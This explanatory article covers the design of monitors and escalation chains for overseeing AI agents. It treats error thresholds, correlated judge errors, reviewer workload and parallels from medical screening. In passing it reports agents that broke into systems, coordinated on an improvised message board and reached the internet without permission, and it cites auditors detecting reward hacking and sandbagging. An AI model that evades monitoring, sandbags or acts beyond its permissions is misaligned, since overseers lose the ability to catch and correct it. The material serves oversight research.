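Once an operator has measured a monitor's error rates, they can estimate the probability that a given case is a failure. They can then clear the case so that the work goes ahead without another check, send it for a full review, or block it without a review. The best choice depends on that probability, the resources a review takes, and the harm that a missed failure or a wrongful block would do.

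### Deriving both thresholds from costs

Let p be the probability of failure, R the cost of a review, M the cost of a missed failure and W the cost of blocking sound work. Assume for now that a review finds every failure and never rejects sound work. The expected cost of each action is then:

- Clear: p × M
- Review: R
- Block: (1 − p) × W

Clearing beats review when p × M is less than R, and blocking beats review when (1 − p) × W is less than R. Rearranging gives the two thresholds:

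- Clear if p < R ÷ M
- Block without review if p > 1 − R ÷ W

Suppose the team would do at most 50 reviews to prevent one missed failure and at most five to prevent one wrongful block. Measured in reviews, R is 1, M is 50 and W is 5. The team should clear cases with a probability of failure below 2%, block those above 80% and review the rest.

No case is worth reviewing once the cost of a review, R, reaches M × W ÷ (M + W), which is 4.5 here. A single threshold of W ÷ (W + M), or 9.1%, then separates the cases to clear from the cases to block.

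### The thresholds in the running example

The table gives the expected cost per task of each action in the running example, where 10% of tasks fail.

| | Failure rate | Clear | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed tasks | 4.3% | 2.17 | 1 | 4.78 |
| Flagged tasks | 77% | 38.5 | 1 | 1.15 |

Review costs least for both groups, because passed tasks are too risky to clear and flagged tasks are too uncertain to block. Reviewing all 10,000 tasks costs 10,000, while clearing the passed tasks and reviewing the flagged ones costs 20,780 because it lets 400 failures through.

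This monitor therefore can't replace review, but reviewers can use it to decide which tasks to check first. If they start with the 780 flagged tasks, they find 600 failures. If they checked tasks in a random order, they would find about 78 in the first 780.

The decision not to block flagged tasks is a close one, and it depends on perfect reviewers. If reviewers miss a share q of failures, a review has an expected cost of R + p × q × M, and the thresholds become:

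- Clear if p < R ÷ [(1 − q) × M]
- Block without review if p > (W − R) ÷ (W + q × M)

If reviewers miss 5% of failures, the clearing threshold rises only from 2% to 2.1%, but the blocking threshold falls from 80% to 53%, so the team should block the flagged tasks. Anyone setting a blocking threshold needs to estimate how often reviewers approve failures.

With perfect reviewers and a base rate of 1%, the team could have cleared every task before the monitor ran, because 1% is below the threshold. A pass lowers the probability of failure to 0.4%, which doesn't change the action. A flag raises it to 23%, so the task needs a review. Acting on the flags reduces the total cost from 5,000 for clearing everything to 2,258 for reviewing the 258 flagged tasks and clearing the rest.

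### Where the three-way rule comes from

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for choosing between two explanations as evidence arrives. After each observation, the tester calculates how many times more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. The tester accepts the first explanation if this ratio rises above an upper limit, accepts the second if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation.

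A report on pattern recognition from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory derives approximate limits for the likelihood ratio from the error rates the tester will accept. Each limit is the chance of making a decision when the case is a failure, divided by the chance of making the same decision when the case is sound. A team that wants to block 95% of failures and no more than 1% of sound cases would block when the ratio reaches 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95, and clear when it falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.05. The test needs new evidence at each step, so asking the same judge model again may not help much.

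Pattern recognition systems also need a "reject option", which lets them decline to classify difficult cases. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for using it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. If either kind of error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the system should decide only when the probability of a given class is below c or above 1 − c. The thresholds derived above reduce to these when M and W both equal 1.

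JPL's report criticises Chow's approach for minimising total error without regard to the type of error. In a monitor with c at 0.2, Chow's rule would clear cases with up to a 20% chance of failure, ten times the limit in the running example. The blocking threshold would still be 80%.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the "testing" threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold. A test is worth doing only between the two, where its result could change the decision.

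*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, illustrates this with a patient whose chest pain is typical of heart disease. The probability of coronary artery disease is 90% before an exercise test, 98% after an abnormal result and 76% after a normal one. Most doctors would start treatment even at 76%, so the test would not affect their decision.

The same reasoning shows when the monitor in the running example is worth running. The thresholds of 2% and 80% correspond to odds of 1 to 49 and 4 to 1. Dividing those odds by the flag ratio of 30 and the pass ratio of 0.41 gives the base rates at which the best action changes:

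| Base rate | Action after a pass | Action after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.07% | Clear | Clear |
| 0.07% to 4.8% | Clear | Review |
| 4.8% to 11.8% | Review | Review |
| 11.8% to 90.7% | Review | Block |
| Above 90.7% | Block | Block |

The monitor changes what the team does only where the last two columns differ. At a base rate of 10%, it is useful only for setting the order of review. A pass saves a review only if the base rate is between 2% and 4.8%. Below 2%, the team would have cleared the task anyway.

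### Ruling heart attacks in and out

Emergency departments already sort patients with chest pain into three groups. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. Under the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) algorithm, staff measure troponin when the patient arrives and again an hour later. They rule out a heart attack if the first reading is very low, or if it is low and hardly changes, and rule one in if the first reading is high or the change is large. They keep the remaining patients under observation.

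Boeddinghaus, Nestelberger and colleagues (2023), in *Association of accompanying dyspnoea with diagnosis and outcome of patients*, tested the algorithm on 2,286 patients with both chest pain and breathlessness. Völschow, Strauß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic validation of a novel high-sensitivity cardiac troponin T assay*, tested a newer version of the blood test on 1,415 patients. Both studies excluded patients whose heart attack was already clear from a particular electrocardiogram pattern.

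| | 2023 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | 56% | 54% |
| Sensitivity of the rule-out boundary | 99.3% | 97.7% |
| Heart attacks among patients ruled out | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Ruled in | 19% | 17% |
| Heart attacks among patients ruled in | 79% | 59% |
| Under observation | 26% | 29% |
| Heart attacks among patients under observation | 18% | 7% |

The two boundaries have different targets. Boeddinghaus and colleagues judged the rule-out boundary by how few heart attacks it missed and the rule-in boundary by how often its positive results were correct, and no single cut-off could have met both standards. The algorithm was wrong for about one in five patients it ruled in and about one in 500 it ruled out.

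One boundary can also become less accurate while the other stays accurate. Among 2,448 patients without breathlessness, 87% of those ruled in had a heart attack, compared with 79% of those ruled in among breathless patients. Breathless patients more often had other heart conditions, which can also raise troponin. The sensitivity of the rule-out boundary was about 99% in both groups. The operator of an AI monitor should likewise track the error rate at each boundary separately.

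Völschow and colleagues used cut-offs from an earlier study, in which the cut-off for ruling out a heart attack had a sensitivity of 99.7%. In the new patients it missed four of 171 heart attacks, all of a type not caused by coronary artery disease. The older blood test performed almost identically on the same patients, so the lower sensitivity probably reflects the patients more than the new test. A monitor's thresholds also need to be checked on cases that weren't used to choose them.

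The lower accuracy among patients ruled in is partly due to the base rate. About 20% of the patients in the 2023 study had heart attacks, compared with 12% in the 2026 study. The base rate also determines which of a monitor's scores justify a block. A score must have a likelihood ratio of 36 to reach the 80% threshold when 10% of tasks fail, but 396 when 1% fail. The operator should keep the probability thresholds fixed and recalculate which scores meet them whenever the base rate changes.

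Both studies may make the algorithm look better than it is. The doctors who decided which patients had really had a heart attack could see troponin results, although in 2026 these came from the older test.

### A plan for the middle group

In the 2023 study, the probability of a heart attack was about 20% before the test and 18% for patients in the observation zone, so the result was almost uninformative for them. These patients also accounted for nearly a quarter of all the heart attacks, which meant doctors could not treat the zone as partly ruling out a heart attack.

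Arslan, Boersma and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Internal Validation of a Practical Model to Identify Observe Patients*, followed 750 patients in the observation zone at a Dutch hospital. After 30 days, half still had no diagnosis that explained their pain, and 8% of the 750 died within a year. The researchers built a separate score for this group from the type of pain, medical history, electrocardiogram and kidney function. A low score identified 37% of the patients as unlikely to have a coronary problem.

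Uncertain cases need information that the troponin readings did not contain, and the score adds it. But the score's sensitivity was only 90%, well below the standard for the first rule-out, and the researchers say it needs testing at other hospitals before doctors use it.

Some policies clear or block every case and leave none for review. *Comprehensive validation of early diagnostic algorithms for myocardial infarction* (Tada, Matano et al., 2023) compared several diagnostic algorithms in about 400 patients at Japanese emergency departments. The ESC algorithm ruled out 46% of patients, ruled in 14% and left 40% unclassified. High-STEACS classified everyone, ruling out 69% and ruling in 32%, but only 22% of the patients it ruled in had a heart attack, compared with 45% for ESC. Neither algorithm missed any heart attacks, but the High-STEACS data included only 27, so its true miss rate could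 be as high as about 10%.

A result that is right 22% of the time can justify more tests, but an operator who blocked work because of it would be wrong nearly four times in five. Requiring every case to be either cleared or blocked can make the policy look more decisive, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence.

The plan for a monitor's middle group should specify who reviews the cases, what extra evidence they get and what happens to work that nobody has time to review. This last choice determines which cases reviewers should take first. If unreviewed work goes ahead, reviewing a flagged task in the running example avoids an expected loss of 38.5, compared with 2.17 for a passed task. If the team blocks unreviewed flagged tasks, reviewing one avoids an expected loss of only 1.15, which is less than the 2.17 for a passed task, so reviewers should start with the passed tasks.

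### One cut-off tuned for accuracy

Teams often choose the cut-off that classifies the most cases correctly. This treats a missed failure and a false alarm as equally bad, so the monitor flags a case only when failure is more likely than not. It clears a case with a 40% chance of failure just as it clears one with a 0.1% chance.

The monitor in the running example is close to this setting. If its scores follow normal curves with equal spread and the d' of 2.31 calculated earlier, the most accurate cut-off at a base rate of 10% gives a sensitivity of 58% and a false alarm rate of 1.8%, compared with the monitor's 60% and 2%.

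If the operator can see the scores and applies the 2% and 80% thresholds to them, the same monitor becomes much more useful:

| Action | Tasks | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5,991 | 30 | 0.5% |
| Review | 3,633 | 625 | 17% |
| Block | 376 | 345 | 92% |

The total cost is about 5,300, compared with 10,000 for reviewing everything. The monitor is no better at telling failures from sound work, but the operator no longer discards most of the information in its scores.

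This gain depends on the shape of the score distributions. If the hidden share is 30%, as in the earlier example, the probability of failure never falls below 3.2%, so no task would qualify for clearing at a 2% threshold.

### Costs that nobody has stated

A team's choices imply how bad it considers each kind of error compared with a review, even if it has never discussed this. If it clears the passed tasks in the running example, it is acting as if a missed failure is at most 23 times as bad as a review (1 ÷ 0.043). If it blocks the flagged tasks, it is acting as if a wrongful block is at most 4.3 times as bad as a review. People who can't come up with such figures themselves may still be able to say whether these are plausible.

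Costs can be hard to compare because they come in different units, such as reviewers' hours and harm to customers. Instead of stating costs, a team can cap the error rate among the cases it accepts and accept as many as possible, or fix the share it accepts and minimise the error rate. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as stated costs do, with a threshold on the expected loss from each case.

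Fixing the share of cases referred for review suits a team with a limited number of reviewers. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes that the bottleneck is sometimes how fast people can process the referred cases, and that Chow had solved this version of the problem by 1957. A team can also set a separate limit on this share for each class if the two kinds of error differ in importance, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes. Its method searches the ROC curve for two thresholds that satisfy both limits.

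A cap on the average error rate is much looser than the same limit applied to each case. Suppose the team in the running example clears as many tasks as it can while keeping the failure rate among them at 2%. Very safe tasks lower the average, so the team can also clear risky ones. With the normal curves used above, it would clear tasks with up to a 15% chance of failure and miss about 167 failures instead of 30. A policy with a 2% limit should specify whether the limit applies to the average or to each case.

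### Scores that are not probabilities

The thresholds apply to probabilities, but a monitor's score may not be a probability, even if it looks like a percentage. A monitor is well calibrated if, for example, about 2% of the cases it gives a 2% chance of failure do fail. If a monitor gives a 1% chance to cases that fail 5% of the time, the team will clear them at an expected loss of 2.5 each, compared with 1 for a review.

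Calibration matters most near the thresholds. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, if the limit is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. An operator can therefore concentrate on labelling cases with scores just below the clearing threshold and just above the blocking one. By the rule of three, if 150 cases from a group contain no failures, the group's failure rate is below 2% with about 95% confidence.

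*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the probabilities are wrong. On satellite and aerial images, a separate threshold for each class worked better. A monitor could similarly use different thresholds for different kinds of task, if each kind has enough labelled cases.

Some cases need review whatever their score. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the available information does not settle the answer, from novel ones, which differ from anything in the training data. A monitor may give a novel case a confident but unreliable score. A separate filter can send novel cases to review before the monitor scores them, for example when an agent starts using a new tool.

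### Harms too large to price

If a failure could destroy a company's only copy of its data, the team may be unable to put a price on it, but it can still assume a very large cost to see what clearing would require. If a missed failure costs as much as 100,000 reviews, the clearing threshold is 0.001%. An audit would need about 300,000 passed cases without a failure to support that threshold. Even at a base rate of 1%, passed tasks in the running example fail at about 400 times the threshold.

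Review may not be safe enough either. If reviewers miss 1% of these failures and a wrongful block is still as bad as five reviews, blocking has the lowest expected loss once the probability of failure exceeds about 0.4%. At that threshold, almost any sign of trouble would justify a block.

For such actions, a fixed rule is more dependable than a threshold on a score. The team can withhold the permission that makes the harm possible, keep a backup that the agent can't reach, or always require approval from more than one person. Where these measures make the harm reversible, they make a missed failure less serious, perhaps enough that the team can set a threshold and test it.

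## Building the escalation chain

Cases that a team can neither clear nor block go to a further check, and sometimes to another after that. Such a chain can make flags more reliable or let fewer failures through, depending on which cases each check receives.

### Confirming flags and rechecking passes

Suppose the team in the running example adds a slower second check with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Assume for now that the two checks make independent errors, so the second also catches 90% of the failures that the first one missed.

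If the second check examines only the 780 flagged tasks, it confirms 540 of the 600 failures and 9 of the 180 false alarms. Failures make up 98% of the confirmed flags, compared with 77% of the original flags. But the second check also dismisses 60 failures, so sensitivity falls from 60% for the first check alone to 54% for the whole chain. This is serial testing, where a case counts as a failure only if both checks flag it.

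In parallel testing, a flag from either check counts, so the second check has to examine the 9,220 tasks that passed the first. It finds 360 of the 400 missed failures and raises 441 new false alarms. Of the 8,419 tasks that pass both checks, 40 (0.5%) are undetected failures.

| Arrangement | Runs of the second check | Failures caught | False alarms | Failure rate among flagged cases | Failure rate among passed cases |
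|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0 | 600 | 180 | 77% | 4.3% |
| Second check on flagged tasks | 780 | 540 | 9 | 98% | 4.9% |
| Second check on passed tasks | 9,220 | 960 | 621 | 61% | 0.5% |
| Lower first threshold, second check on flagged tasks | 4,580 | 882 | 180 | 83% | 1.3% |

With independent errors, the rates combine by multiplication:

- Serial: sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂, and false alarm rate = (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)
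- Parallel: share of failures missed = (1 − Se₁) × (1 − Se₂), and specificity = Sp₁ × Sp₂

Confirming flags with a second check never reduces misses, because failures the first check didn't flag don't reach the second. The second check usually adds some misses by dismissing correct flags, as the second stage of the Claude Code classifier did.

The last row of the table shows a compromise. The first monitor uses the lower threshold from the earlier comparison, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 60%, and the second check removes most of the false alarms. The second check runs half as often as in parallel testing, and the chain still catches 88% of failures. This only works if the first monitor's scores distinguish the extra failures from sound work. If some failures get the same scores as sound work, the team has to send passed tasks to a check that can tell them apart.

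Teams should not treat a flag that the second check dismisses as an ordinary pass. In the serial arrangement, 60 of the 231 dismissed flags are real failures. This 26% failure rate is six times the rate among tasks that the first monitor passed. A team that can do only a few extra reviews could start with these flags.

### When both checks miss the same failures

Now suppose that the second check catches 90% of the failures that the first monitor flagged, but only 30% of those it missed, perhaps because both checks overlook subtle errors. In parallel testing, it finds 120 of the 400 missed failures. The other 280 are among the 8,659 passed tasks, a failure rate of 3.2%, which is still above the 2% clearing threshold after 9,220 extra checks and 441 extra false alarms.

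The team might not notice this if it tested the second check only on failures that the first monitor had flagged. It would measure a sensitivity of 90%, while the true figure across all failures would be 66%. If the second check really caught 90% of all 1,000 failures, it would miss only 100, so the failure rate among passed tasks could be no higher than about 1.2%, however closely the two checks' errors were related. The team therefore needs to test the second check on failures that the first one missed, such as those found in an audit of passed cases.

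Confirmed flags are also less reliable when the two checks make the same errors. If the second check repeated half of the first monitor's 180 false alarms instead of 5%, 86% of confirmed flags would be failures rather than 98%.

### How often AI judges err together

Asking the same model again gives the least new information. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by sampling one model several times on a set of paired answers. Errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within Qwen3 juries and 0.66 to 0.71 within MiniMax juries, where 1 means the votes are always right or wrong together. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by about 8 percentage points, compared with less than one point for predictions that allowed for the correlation.

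Judges from different companies also share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be better. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among all six frontier judges tested, the errors of judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of Gemini models with each other.

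A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

- Effective number of judges = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

For the three frontier judges, this gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or 1.4. This number measures how much the votes narrow the uncertainty in an average, not how many failures a chain will catch. For that, it is more useful to know how often a second judge repeats the first one's mistakes. At an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, this happens about 60% of the time, so a second frontier judge would correct only about 40% of the first one's errors, not far from the 30% in the example above.

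*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators, and some items were ambiguous even to people. But differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

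Both studies counted errors of every kind on questions with two or three possible answers, and neither measured a monitor's misses directly. They still give good reason to doubt that unanimous approval from several leading models is much stronger evidence than approval from one.

### What makes two checks different

Changing the prompt or the supplier may do little to make errors independent. Hossain and colleagues asked five open-weight models for verdicts in two formats, and on their main test set the errors were as correlated across formats as within them. The errors of a frontier judge and a much weaker open-weight model were less correlated, at 0.07.

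The weaker model's independence comes with lower accuracy, as the open-weight judges were wrong about a third of the time. At these rates, one of them would disagree with roughly 55% of a frontier judge's errors, but also with about a third of its correct verdicts. Another frontier judge would disagree with fewer of the errors, about 40%, but with only 3–4% of the correct verdicts. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three judges from different companies reached 93.3% without them. On a second test set, where frontier judges were less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

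Checks differ more reliably when they use different evidence. If the first monitor reads an agent's code, the second can run it. If the first reads the agent's report, the second can inspect the files the agent changed. In Xu's study of data leaks, rerunning the service revealed leaks that no further review of the original transcript could have found.

Two monitors that both start from an agent's own explanation may accept the same bad excuse. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, used AI models to help read about 1,300 transcripts from agents that had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. To reduce this risk, one of the two monitors could work only from the agent's commands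 and their effects.

Checks that seem separate can also depend on the same faulty input. In the physics study described earlier, a wrong reference answer led most monitors to approve solutions that matched it. A second model given the same reference would probably repeat the error, but deriving the answer by another method could reveal it.

### A follow-up that can settle the question

Doctors who design screening programmes have long had to decide what should follow a first test. In 1968 the World Health Organization published a report by Max Wilson and Gunnar Jungner on when to screen apparently healthy people for disease. *Half a Century of Wilson & Jungner* explains that the report was a response to growing awareness that "deceptively easy" tests could do harm without helping the people tested.

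The report's ten principles are still in use, and *ISNS General Guidelines for Neonatal Bloodspot Screening 2025* (2025) adopts them as the framework for testing newborns. Several concern what happens after the test: there must be facilities for diagnosis and treatment, an accepted treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. Finding cases should also be a continuing process.

Under these principles, a team shouldn't start raising flags from an AI monitor until it has a second check that can settle whether a failure occurred, enough people or computing power to run that check, and a written rule for what to do with the result. If the second check only produces another suspicion, the team still can't decide what to do. The second check may need access to logs, credentials or test environments that the monitor lacks, and the person who receives the result needs the authority to stop the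 work.

OpenAI had a flag of this kind before the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. A month earlier, another internal team had seen an agent use the same board and agents reach the internet without permission.

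The monitor had raised an alert, and responders had found the cause. But they lacked a follow-up to establish how far the activity went, or a rule that unexplained communication between agents is enough to halt a run. Staff might also have judged the alert differently if the earlier observations had been attached to it. Two flags about the same system are worth combining, as long as they come from different evidence.

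### The hours behind a flag rate

A team can estimate the reviewing time it needs before it turns a monitor on:

- Reviewer hours = number of tasks × flag rate × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose the agent in the running example attempts 10,000 tasks a week and a review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing every task would take 2,500 hours a week. Reviewing the first monitor's 780 flags takes 195 hours, or six to seven people who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews. Parallel testing produces 1,581 flags, which take 395 hours to review, or about 13 people. With serial testing, people review only the 549 confirmed flags, which takes 137 hours.

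When failures become rarer, total review time falls, but reviewers spend longer finding each one. At a base rate of 1%, the first monitor raises 258 flags, which take 65 hours to review. That is about 65 minutes for each real failure found, up from about 20 minutes at a base rate of 10%.

Hall and Thompson tested recent models as auditors of agent transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled. With the false alarm rate limited to 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a high score, and about 80% of sandbagging, where it hides what it can do. If 1% of 10,000 transcripts contained sandbagging, an auditor with those rates would find 80 cases and raise 495 false alarms. Reviewing all 575 flagged transcripts would take 144 hours, including 124 spent on false alarms. They conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how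 common misbehaviour is, but not yet practical where a team has to catch nearly every case. Most of the sandbagging cases came from models told to sabotage the task, so natural cases could be harder or easier to spot.

Average hours also understate the staff a team needs, because flags don't arrive evenly. For one reviewer, with flags arriving at random and review times that vary widely around their average, queueing theory gives:

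- Average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. With 15-minute reviews, flags wait an hour on average if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 4 hours 45 minutes if the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. For an average wait of 30 minutes, the reviewer has to be free a third of the time. A team that staffs its queue to keep everyone fully busy will have long delays even in ordinary weeks.

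The chain therefore needs a default action for flags that nobody reviews in time. The software company MindStudio reports that OpenAI introduced one after the Hugging Face incident, automatically shutting down the affected activity if a person doesn't review and clear a severe alert within 30 minutes. Under that rule, a shortage of reviewers interrupts work instead of letting a suspected failure continue. The rule also pressures reviewers to clear alerts quickly, so a team that adopts it should check a sample of the cleared alerts.

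### Trusting flags and trusting silence

In a 2001 article in *Human Factors*, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people can trust an alarm system. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alarm, and reliance means taking no action when it is silent. A monitor whose flags are much more trustworthy than its passes deserves much more compliance than reliance.

In a 2006 study of simulated drone flights, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested how an automated aid's false alarms and misses affect the people using it. Participants flew the drone and searched for targets while the aid watched for system failures. They handled system failures worse when the aid gave false alarms. When it missed failures, they did worse on their other tasks, as would be expected if they had stopped relying on the aid and were watching the gauges themselves.

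Compliance and reliance aren't completely separate. In a 2007 experiment with Jason McCarley, Dixon and Wickens found that an aid prone to false alarms reduced both, while one prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance. The aid prone to false alarms also hurt overall performance more. In a review of 20 studies the same year, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid.

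These results support keeping false alarms low for flags that go to people, since reviewers who stop believing a monitor's flags lose the benefit of its more reliable evidence. The results are less reassuring about work that the monitor passes. People in the drone simulator could check the gauges and discover that the aid had missed something, but people who receive work that an AI monitor has passed seldom find out about a miss, so they don't learn to rely on the monitor less. Good flags may even make the problem worse if users assume that a monitor that is usually right about failures is also right when it flags nothing.

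A green tick on a passed task invites people to rely on the result. It can help to label the task "not flagged" instead and show beside it the latest audit's failure rate for passed tasks, which is 4.3% in this case.

### Reviewers who rarely see a failure

Human reviewers also miss more failures when failures are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

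Experts show the same effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast screening clinic, where cancer is very rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases as a separate set, half of them with cancer, they missed 12%. Reading an agent's transcript differs from searching a picture, so the exact rates may not carry over. The effect may still help explain why testers in Anthropic's coding study approved most of the dangerous commands, since each session contained just one such command.

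A reviewer who judges flagged tasks well can still miss failures among passed tasks. Reviewers expect to find failures among flagged tasks because 77% of them are failures in the running example, compared with 4.3% of passed tasks. If reviewers miss 30% of the failures in an audit of 500 passed tasks, they'll report about 15 instead of 22, and the team will estimate the monitor's sensitivity at 68% when it is 60%.

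The team can mix known failures into the queue without telling reviewers which they are. This makes failures less rare and measures how many the reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted failures, the team can estimate the total number of real failures by multiplying the number found by 20 ÷ 14. Airport X-ray systems test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fictional weapons. The planted failures need to be as hard to spot as the real ones, or the correction will be too small.

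### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI's system for watching its own AI agents combines most of these elements. The version the company described in March 2026 had one automated stage. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read each agent's actions and internal reasoning after the session ended, then sent suspicious cases to people.

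By October 29, when OpenAI published OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), there were four automated layers and a human response:

| Layer | Check |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes |
| 1 | A model-based reviewer |
| 2 | An investigative agent |
| 3 | An automated investigation |
| Last | Human response |

The escalation chain is meant to let responders step in before an incident gets worse. The checks that need the least computing run first, since a probe can read activations the model computes anyway, while an investigation takes far more computing. This order saves money only if the later layers handle a small share of the traffic.

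When each layer of the chain examines only what the previous one forwards, missed failures accumulate. If four layers each forward 90% of the real failures they receive, people see 66% of the failures that entered the chain. At 95% each, they see 81%. The first layer should tolerate many false alarms, because later layers cannot recover failures that the first one discards.

OpenAI also audits current internal traffic, which can reveal failures that the layers missed. It tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and has people try to defeat them (red-teaming). Unlike recorded incidents, simulated attacks can include kinds of failure that nobody has caught, though they may not resemble what agents really do.

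A chain also misses any activity that never enters it. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models practise tasks for reward. OpenAI now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. If failures are equally common in covered and uncovered activity, a chain that covers 80% of activity and catches 90% of the failures there catches only 72% of all failures. Teams should count uncovered activity as passed when they report how much their monitoring catches.

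### Alarms that come too late

A monitor can catch a failure and still not prevent any harm. *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34* reproduces a 1957 list, a forerunner of Wilson and Jungner's screening principles, in which the value of a true positive depends on how much early detection improves the patient's prospects. For an agent that can delete data or send messages, the value of a correct flag depends mostly on whether it comes before the action.

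The usual measures don't account for this. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of space. They marked where the loop began in each faulty response. They trained probes on three small open models and set the threshold so that about 5% of healthy responses would trigger an alarm.

| Model | Loops detected | First alarms that came before the loop | Same share for random alarms |
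|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 100% | 66–72% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 58% or more | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 26–39% | 17% |

All the probes scored almost equally well by area under the ROC curve, with values above 0.99. On two of the models, a rule that fired only on the last token a response was allowed scored as well or better, although it fired too late to warn anyone. This measure would therefore have been a poor way to choose a probe that warns early.

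Early warning was also less reliable on types of question that the probes had not seen in training. The simpler probes for Llama and Mistral still detected almost every loop, but only 20% of first alarms for Llama and 12% for Mistral came in time. Loops are a mild failure in small models, and they develop in a recognisable way. The study leaves open whether probes can anticipate an agent's decision to break a rule.

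To measure what a monitor can prevent, a team can multiply two rates:

- Share of failures prevented = sensitivity × share of alarms that come in time

If the monitor in the running example ran while agents worked, and 65% of its correct flags came before the harmful step, it could prevent at most 39% of failures. A monitor that reviews sessions after they end can't prevent harm done in those sessions, however sensitive it is. It can still help prevent the same failure from happening again, and reviewing afterward is often enough when the team can undo the damage.

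An alarm is in time only if it leaves enough time to respond. On Apertus and Llama, the typical first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens, or word fragments, before the loop. At 50 tokens a second, that leaves about three to five seconds, which is enough for software to halt the model but not for a person to read the alert. A 30-minute deadline for human review protects against a fast, irreversible action only if the agent pauses until someone has reviewed the flag.

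Pausing on every flag means that each false alarm delays sound work. A team can limit the delay by holding only the actions it can't reverse and letting the rest of the session continue. For example, an agent could go on editing files in a copy of a project while its request to delete the original waits for a reviewer.

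## Letting passed cases skip human review

A monitor saves the most reviewing time when no person looks at the cases it passes. This is also its riskiest use, because no reviewer can catch the failures it misses. Researchers have tested the idea most thoroughly in breast cancer screening, where AI software could clear mammograms (breast X-rays) without a radiologist reading them.

In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and discussion settles any disagreements. American programmes usually rely on one radiologist. If an image still looks suspicious, the programme calls the woman back for more tests. Radiologists call this a recall, a different meaning from the machine-learning term for sensitivity. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so radiologists spend nearly all their reading time on normal images. In monitoring terms, a cancer is a failure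 and a "normal" label from the software is a pass.

### How screening programmes can use AI

The main designs differ in how many people still read an examination that the software considers low-risk:

| Design | What the software does | Readers for a low-risk examination |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-out device | Removes low-risk examinations from the queue | None |
| Decision referral | Labels confident normals, refers the rest and warns about dismissed suspicious cases | None, if the label is final |
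| Risk allocation | Decides whether one or two radiologists read | One |
| One of two readers | Replaces the second radiologist | One |
| Additional read | Rechecks examinations that the radiologists have cleared | Two |

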